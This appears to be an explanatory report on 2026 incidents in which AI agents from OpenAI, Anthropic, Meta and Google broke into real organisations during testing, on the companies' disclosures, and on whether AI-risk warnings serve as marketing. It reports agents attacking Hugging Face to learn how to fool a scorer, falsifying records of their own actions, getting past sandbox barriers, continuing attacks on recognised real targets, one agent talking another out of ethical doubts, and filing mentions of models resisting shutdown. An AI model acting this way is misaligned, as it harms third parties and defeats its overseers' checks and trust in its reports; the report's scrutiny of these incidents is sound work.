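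### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents behind the attack had been searching Hugging Face's data for the answers to a test. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and came to a different conclusion.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of making contact with one another. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and fail them for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer apparently made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

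For someone who fears an AI revolt, METR's version is in one way more worrying than the original story. In the original, the agents resemble a student who steals an answer sheet to get a better mark. In METR's version, the student breaks into an office to learn how to deceive the examiner, and so is also working against the person whose job is to catch cheats. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But the agents' goal was a pass mark, and METR's main findings showed no sign of hostility to people. The incident fits, on a small scale, the kind of revolt that comes from a badly specified goal.

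Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The ratio between the two groups is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

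OpenAI quotes some agents that refused to take part because the attack was unethical, and one that dropped its doubts when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. These quotations come from the reasoning that models write as they work. That reasoning is the best available evidence of motive, but it may not reveal everything that influenced a decision. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

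### "Misconfigured", "escaped", "rogue" and "attack"

Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a "misconfiguration", which suggests human error rather than ill intent by the model. A Meta spokesperson used the same word but said who was at fault, citing "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, which gave it reason to stop, but it carried on each time.

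"Escaped" implies a captive that wants to be free. The word fairly describes how OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around them, though they were seeking a test score, not freedom, but it fits Claude badly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out", whereas Anthropic denied that any of them had deliberately tried to. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished the cases, explaining that setup errors had given Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access while OpenAI's agent had found its own way out. Editors could also change the impression a story gave by changing its headline. The PBS website ran an Associated Press report as Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, while Fortune ran what appears to be the same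 report as Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* calls the Medicare agent "rogue", which suggests that an AI system has turned against its owner. The word is frightening, but it also makes the owner seem less responsible, much as "rogue trader" makes a bank sound like a victim of its own employee. OpenAI had chosen the agent's task and run the agent without the safeguards of its public models.

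"Attack" accurately describes what happened to Hugging Face, since many of the agents recognised that the company lay outside their task. In everyday speech, however, the word also implies a wish to do harm, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI told Australians that its models "took actions we did not intend", while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing its own intentions and Albanese was describing the agent's behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison covers both with the label "accidental cyberattacks", which he uses for such cases on his weblog (Willison, 2026).

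A plain sentence avoids most of these problems: while looking for statistics, an OpenAI agent entered a government server that had denied it access, and nobody at OpenAI had told it to. This tells readers who did what and lets them decide separately how much to blame the company.

### How complete the reports were

OpenAI published by far the longest account of any company, a 37-page technical report, on 26 August, alongside 91 pages from METR and Redwood. In its report, OpenAI disclosed embarrassing facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided the test did not need to stop. The agents entered Hugging Face two weeks later. Axios put these missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before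 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI was less consistent about how much fault it admitted. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Without them, readers cannot judge how far their wording encouraged the behaviour.

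OpenAI's report on Hugging Face attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". When the report was published, OpenAI had known for at least two weeks that another of its agents had entered the Medicare portal, and it had not yet told Australia. The report was about Hugging Face, so its scope did not require it to mention Medicare, but readers trying to judge how rare such behaviour was would have wanted to know about the other incident.

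Anthropic's account was shorter and candid about its models' behaviour. It described each incident separately and admitted that the lengths Claude Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, even if the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although it had also described a misunderstanding with Irregular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the victims. Withholding the names protects organisations that did nothing wrong and may still have weak security, but it also prevents journalists from asking them whether Anthropic's account is accurate.

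Meta disclosed much less. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, told NPR listeners that Meta's statement was brief and vague. The public learned from an unnamed source, quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Meta's model had altered the victim's internal systems.

Google said its model stopped in all three cases before doing further damage. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the newest model also ended its attack after concluding that the target was real. ETV Bharat, however, reported that Claude had not stopped and contrasted it with Google's model.

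### Who checked the accounts

OpenAI's Hugging Face report is the only one of these accounts accompanied by a published outside investigation, which METR and Redwood conducted. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and these excluded the first warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's response was also out of scope. The company could remove non-public information from the investigators' text, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

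METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also acknowledged that worries about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting decisions. METR's findings on the agents' motives are still much stronger evidence than OpenAI's word alone, because its researchers read messages and reasoning that OpenAI had not selected for publication. But the researchers did not verify OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen in advance.

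Anthropic announced on 30 July that it was discussing a similar review with METR, and about a month later it was still planning one. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

Companies also revised their reports as they learned more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later disclosed its agents' limited use of four accounts on other services. He argues that such changes are not a failure as long as the company dates and announces them. This also supports publishing early, since a first report need not be final.

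### The Medicare delay

A company that finds a weakness in someone else's system has a good reason to delay publishing it, because criminals could use it before the owner makes repairs, but that is no reason to delay telling the owner. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September. Someone else could have found and used the weakness for at least 34 days after OpenAI knew of it, 29 of which passed before OpenAI told the agency.

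Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave two reasons for the company's delay in reporting the breach at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC reports that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, so they did not contact any minister. Jo Briskey, who chaired the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon accepted that it was better to warn people with partial information and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

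The government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show that officials rated the incident "low impact" and worried that OpenAI might announce it first. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The public announcement came 43 days after OpenAI's internal record and 14 days after the government received the warning.

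Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists far more harmful Australian breaches, including one at the insurer Medibank that exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. The Medicare case probably alarmed people more for what it implied about future risks than for the damage it did. The long silence probably added to the alarm, because it suggested that OpenAI was hiding something or had lost track of its agents.

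Google gave a different reason for not announcing its incidents. It did not consider them an example of misalignment and, according to ETV Bharat, said its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google made sure the three victims knew, which was its most urgent duty. But its model had guessed a password and entered a real company's system before it stopped. The public also needs to hear about cases that end well, because otherwise nobody outside the companies can tell how often models stop.

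### Pauses, apologies and later incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and using the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It later paused a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the models it intended to release, and on 26 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Pausing work is a bigger sacrifice than apologizing, although outsiders cannot easily check what work continued.

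OpenAI also promised closer monitoring. It calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That probably overstates how well the system would catch another incident, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one, and the next may look different. Alerts also don't help if staff let the test continue, as they did after the one on 27 June. Under a new rule, staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

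Kwon opened his testimony in October with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to attend, and that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. By the time Kwon testified, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Some of these may have been less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, but the number suggests that the five cases in the table are a small part of the total. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in in September, and told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding any breach of an Australian government website.

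The week before the hearing, OpenAI had taken no more than 48 hours to warn the New South Wales government about another hack. The company was notifying victims much faster than in August, but its new precautions had not prevented the intrusion. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents, which the Australian government was considering. By late November, the Australian government was planning to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

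## Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI called the company's warning "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon released its own security tool and restricted access to it, as Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* points out. Altman may have come to share Anthropic's worry, or OpenAI may have copied a tactic that seemed to work.

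People who call the warnings a sales pitch can mean that they make the product look powerful, distract regulators from the harm AI does today, lead to rules that suit large companies, or make a company seem honest for admitting the danger. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

### Danger as proof of power

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues that AI companies are valued so highly that they have to appear to be selling something extremely powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it.

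His own research suggests a limit to this argument. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Some suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a eulogy. When AI companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they seem mostly to promise convenience. If talk of danger helps sales, it probably does so among investors, business customers and journalists.

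Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) similarly suggests that companies publish accounts of alarming model behavior in system cards because the public's awe is excellent free advertising. In 2023, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the model got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The card did not mention the prompts and other help that human testers gave the model, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story in nearly the same form. By omitting these details, OpenAI made the model look more independent than it was, but the omissions don't show why OpenAI did so. The article also treats system cards as voluntary, which they were in 2023, but since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a safety report with each of their most powerful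 new models.

A frightening ability can help sell an AI model, but a frightening fault can put buyers off. Mythos could find flaws that human experts had missed, which is alarming but also useful to any company that wants to repair its software. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, which made it a worse product, and OpenAI shelved it. Serazio jokes that an AI able to end civilisation can surely deal with your emails, but a bank might not want to use a program that breaks into other companies' servers.

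Investors have the same reason for caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, says misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, and that small investors "have every reason to question that path".

Many investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the 93 pages of risks in its listing document. The company sold the shares in November 2026 at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and finished the day 17% above the offer price. The sale was disappointing by another measure, however. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that $83 a share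 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees, compared with the $2 trillion under discussion in early October.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year had risen from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion. That growth would attract investors even if the company never mentioned danger. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised $75 billion in June with a risk section less than half as long as Anthropic's, so a company can evidently raise a large sum without dwelling on catastrophe.

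Fast Company considers the warnings poor marketing. It cites a March poll for NBC in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone with a speech about how it might damage democracy. But it notes that people use AI more even as their opinion of it worsens, so an unpopular technology can still sell well.

### Whether a sincere company would stop

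In June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport attacked an Anthropic report on AI systems that improve themselves as "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report that says its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

Newport argues that the companies are in the wrong whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they think their products might destroy the economy or the human species, they should stop work and try to make everyone else stop. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and justify the cost.

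Anthropic's position is that the danger is real and that a careful company can reduce it by taking part. That is coherent only if

P(disaster | the company takes part) < P(disaster | the company stops)

A careful developer might lower the risk by inventing safety methods or persuading governments to act, but it might also raise the risk by making its rivals hurry. Nobody can measure either probability, and a company that earns billions by taking part has an obvious reason to favour the answer that lets it continue. Newport uses his Ford example to mock this position but doesn't refute it.

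The comparison with Ford also looks weaker after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. If trucks had caught fire during Ford's own tests, few people would want the company to keep quiet.

One of Newport's readers replied that oil companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, and carried on. AI developers could likewise keep selling their products and still mean their warnings. Another reader pointed out that oil companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies publicise it, and thought Google DeepMind could be calmer because Google already made money. Anthropic and OpenAI have indeed depended more on outside investors and given more dramatic warnings, although DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside their leaders.

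### People with nothing to sell

Many people who give the same warnings have no AI product to sell. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by the science writer Philip Ball, lists several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of human extinction in a 2014 book, and the physicist Stephen Hawking repeatedly gave the same warning. In 2025, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a risk above 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable".

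Authors want to sell books, and campaign groups need donations. But Soares and Yudkowsky want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, which would ruin the companies whose products they are accused of advertising.

Ball isn't persuaded by these people's standing. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines, and that interviewers assume the people who build AI must know best. His argument is a good reason to ask for evidence instead of credentials, but it does not show that the warnings began as marketing.

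Several founders also held these views before they had an AI product. Early in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI began as a non-profit because its founders thought the technology too risky to leave to the profit motive. However, a belief held before a company had products can later become profitable, and the company chooses when and how strongly to express it.

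A warning can serve its speaker and also be true, but the speaker's interest affects how much a listener should learn from it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. Its developer always warns about dangerous models and gives a false alarm about one safe model in ten. After a warning, the odds are

(1 / 9) × (1 / 0.1) = 10 to 9, or about 53%

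Now suppose that warnings help sales, so the developer also gives a false alarm about eight safe models in ten. The odds are then

(1 / 9) × (1 / 0.8) = 1.25 to 9, or about 12%

If a developer warned about every model, its warnings would leave a listener's estimate of the risk at the initial 10%. The profit motive makes a warning less informative, but it is no reason to think the model is safer than the listener first assumed. Outside evidence largely avoids this problem, so the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos are more informative than an executive's opinion of it.

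### Future catastrophe and present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, regards the warnings as misdirection. In a 2026 BBC article, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, she called them part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) also quotes her on what the companies want people to overlook, including "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation".

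Kayser-Bril (2026) develops this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He begins with a 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette company executives agreed to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk up a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and fake videos look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it.

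Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. In 2021, the European Commission's list of AI risks did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023, while the Act was under negotiation, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the developers' statement about extinction and praised voluntary rules in the United States. He writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

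The dates fit his argument, but ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, which gave politicians a separate reason to think about more powerful systems. Talk of catastrophe may have weakened the rules on present harms, but the Act that passed in 2024 still banned some existing practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulated AI used in hiring. It also added duties for the most powerful models.

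Kayser-Bril also notes that Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium, which they then ignored. The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, so it is weak evidence of those companies' strategy. Kayser-Bril doubts that AI executives ever met to agree on a strategy. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

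A better test is how companies respond when lawmakers propose rules to prevent catastrophe. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it qualified support, and the governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe were mainly a way to keep lawmakers busy with the future, the three opponents should have welcomed the bill. Their opposition fits the simpler motive of avoiding costly rules about any kind of harm. It also gives critics grounds to doubt how seriously those companies take their own warnings.

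Researchers have tested whether news of catastrophe distracts the public, but their experiments cannot show whether it distracted European lawmakers or whether anyone meant it to.

The comparison with tobacco also shows that warnings can create legal risk for a company. Cigarette companies denied harm partly because admitting it would have helped people sue them. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The companies' own warnings may help the groups argue that the developers knew of the danger.

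### Rules that suit large firms

An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger lets large technology companies avoid regulation and gain more control over AI's future. Other critics think the companies want regulation, but only if large companies alone can afford to comply.

A rule can favour large firms by costing every firm the same amount. If each developer had to spend $10 million on an outside audit, the bill would equal 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but all the revenue of a start-up that brought in $10 million. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, and bootleggers support it because it removes their competitors. Altman may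 have had either motive, or both, when he told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models.

Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small companies, as California's did. The vetoed bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the law that followed in 2025 placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such rules put most of the cost on the companies giving the warnings.

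The claim is stronger when a company restricts access to a model it says is dangerous. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos, such as Apple, could start repairing their software while most small firms had to wait. Anthropic could defend this choice because billions of people use those partners' products, but the choice still gave an advantage to companies that were already dominant.

Political spending shows that AI companies and their leaders do not all want the same rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many restrictions on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. A non-profit linked to Leading the Future has also run reassuring advertisements about the benefits of AI.

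Anthropic could gain from laws that require what it already does, and Leading the Future's supporters could gain from having few laws. But Leading the Future is the industry's richest political fund, and it would probably not oppose so many AI laws if the whole industry were using fear to obtain favourable ones.

### Admitting a fault

The Straits Times column *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* offers a psychological explanation for the warnings. It cites studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers became more persuasive by acknowledging weaknesses in their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners.

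In the best known of these studies, Carl Hovland and colleagues played American soldiers radio talks during the Second World War arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only arguments for that view, while another also mentioned arguments against it. Overall, the two worked about equally well. The two-sided version did better with soldiers who had disagreed at the start and with those who had finished high school, but worse with the others.

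In 1999, Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments and found that messages that raised an objection and refuted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the objection unanswered were generally less persuasive. In advertising, unanswered objections made the speaker more credible but had no clear effect on how persuasive the message was.

These findings may not apply well to AI. Advertisers who admit a fault usually pick a small one, such as a limited choice of colours, and experiments cannot offer people a product that might really end the world. But an AI company that says AI is dangerous is admitting a fault its competitors also have, so if it adds that it is unusually careful, it may gain trust while its rivals share the damage.

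In July 2026, Anthropic ran a campaign called "There's Hope in Hard Questions". According to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire*, the campaign's film opens with a burning house and cuts to facial-recognition cameras, a person sleeping on the street, miners and rows of gravestones. Voices ask whether AI can be trusted and who would stop it if necessary. The film then becomes more hopeful and promises greater openness from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Doomsday Or Safety?* reports that the film lasts 90 seconds and that the company said it wanted to encourage public discussion of AI's risks and governance.

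Altman wrote that he had mistaken the advertisement for satire and checked the account's name for a misspelling. As the head of Anthropic's main competitor, he was not a neutral critic. But many viewers also found the advertisement creepy, and several marketing professionals thought people would remember the graves rather than the promise. Others praised it as honest.

International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* reports that some marketing analysts saw a familiar strategy in the ad. Tobacco companies acknowledged harm when they began to sell products they described as less harmful, and banks adopted a confessional tone after the 2008 financial crisis. O'Keefe's results suggest why the strategy may have worked poorly for Anthropic. The film raised the question of who would "hit the brakes" but did not answer it. An advertisement that leaves such a question open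 may make its sponsor seem more honest without making the product more appealing.

The film had 3.3 million views on X within days, but some viewers presumably watched it to see what Altman was laughing at. The view count does not show whether Anthropic gained or lost customers.

### Changes of tone during 2026

AI companies alternated between more and less frightening messages as their share listings approached. If fear were simply the best way to sell AI, they should have used more of it during that time.

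The Straits Times reports that in January Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In February, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. These warnings fit the sales-pitch explanation well, because the automation that threatens office workers could also reduce their employers' wage bills.

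As public opinion soured, executives softened their forecasts of job loss and offered more reassurance. On 6 April, OpenAI published a 13-page paper suggesting a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and a four-day working week. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a stock market listing, and OpenAI made a similar announcement a week later. Both companies had reason to reassure the public, because angry voters can block data centres and elect politicians who favour strict rules. Executives may also have softened their forecasts because they had come to think the earlier ones were wrong.

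Anthropic's July campaign raised the dangers of AI again, and in September Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Mint's *AI doomsaying*, an opinion column, compares the executives to Odysseus, who asked his crew to tie him to the mast, but argues that they really wanted to sell every share in their coming listings. It says the industry had too few examples of AI earning quick returns for businesses, and that stories about dangerous agents attract more attention than stories about efficiency.

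That explanation fits Anthropic, which listed two months later, better than OpenAI. A company using fear to sell shares would be expected to go public, and OpenAI is not doing so in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes Altman calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment" for a listing because of the work needed on safety. *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express) reports that he also said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade.

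But the delay probably did OpenAI little harm. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. The company had raised $122 billion in March and did not need the money from going public right away. Altman gave a safety reason for a timetable that OpenAI had already largely settled on.

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It let the companies assure a worried public that someone would be watching, without obliging them to slow down. This was a good result for companies that wanted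 to avoid regulation, but it may also have been the most that companies that had sincerely asked for binding rules could get from a president who had rejected a slowdown.

| Message in 2026 | Motive it fits | Motive it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of huge job losses, January and February | Selling labour-saving software to employers | Winning over workers |
| Softer forecasts and policy proposals, from spring | Calming voters before a share listing | Selling through fear |
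| Anthropic's campaign, July | Appearing honest and careful | Calming the public |
| Calls for slower development, September | Alarm at the summer's break-ins, or a leading company's wish to keep its lead | Promising investors the fastest possible growth |
| White House accord, September | Reassuring voters and avoiding binding rules | Using alarm to obtain strict laws |

No single motive fits every row. Companies speak to employers, voters, investors and regulators, and a message that pleases one group can annoy another. Sincere concern fits the summer rows better than the spring ones, because the break-ins gave executives new reasons for alarm, but nothing comparable explains the milder tone in spring.

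### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Investors can sue if the document contains a false statement or leaves out something important, which gives Anthropic's S-1 a legal weight that its advertisement lacks. However, listing a risk in an S-1 does not oblige the company to reduce it.

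The threat of lawsuits encourages lawyers to list everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, an expert on share listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's list was still unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story, reports that risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX's risks took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or about 15% at most. The same story suggests that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

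In September, before the press had seen Anthropic's filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a business risk. In the filing, Anthropic says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Elsewhere it describes risks to the company itself. For example, if models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, this "could adversely affect our business". An accident with another company's model could do the same by turning the public against the whole industry.

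| Subject | Advertising and public remarks | S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An "age of miracles" | AI can be used "for ill as well as good" |
| Control | "Can AI be trusted?" | Models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail |
| AI that builds AI | Development must slow so that safety can catch up | Faults could pass to new models and be hard to detect |
| Paying for a disaster | Not a theme of the July film | Insurers may be unable to cover the damage |

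The phrase "age of miracles" comes from Amodei's video for investors, quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). In the same video, he said that Anthropic had to manage AI's risks carefully. The advertising and the filing each present both sides, but the filing is far more specific about what might go wrong. The admission about insurance is especially hard to explain as a boast, because it means investors are being told that a disaster could cost more than anyone has agreed to pay.

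thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document very differently from the headlines. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly routine, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, its lawyers and bankers did not expect more alarm to sell more shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* emphasises the other half of the message, that Anthropic takes a "different approach from that of a typical company" and is well placed to deal with the risks.

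The advertising and the filing differ most on slowing down. The July film raised the question of who would hit the brakes. According to thezvi, Anthropic states in the S-1 that it will admit outside evaluators but will not pace development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a firmer promise from the day of the listing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, take "as long as is necessary", and not bend to business or political pressure. The two statements are compatible if he meant only that Anthropic would delay its own models until it was confident in them, but he gave no test for deciding when it was.

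Keeping the promise could be expensive. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate (4 × $16.96 billion = $67.8 billion). The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the listing, so it could afford to delay a model for some months, but a halt of several years would be much harder.

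Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry, because its seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders could therefore choose safety over profit, although their wealth now depends on the share price.

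## What warnings do to belief, trust and demands for regulation

In experiments, reading about an AI catastrophe made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause one, while their concern about present harms stayed about the same. These results give little support to the argument by Emily Bender and other critics that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. The evidence on how warnings affect trust and demands for regulation is weaker, because most of it comes from polls taken while many other things were also changing.

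### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through the website Prolific. Participants read five headlines with a few lines of text about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across the three sets.

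Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
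|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
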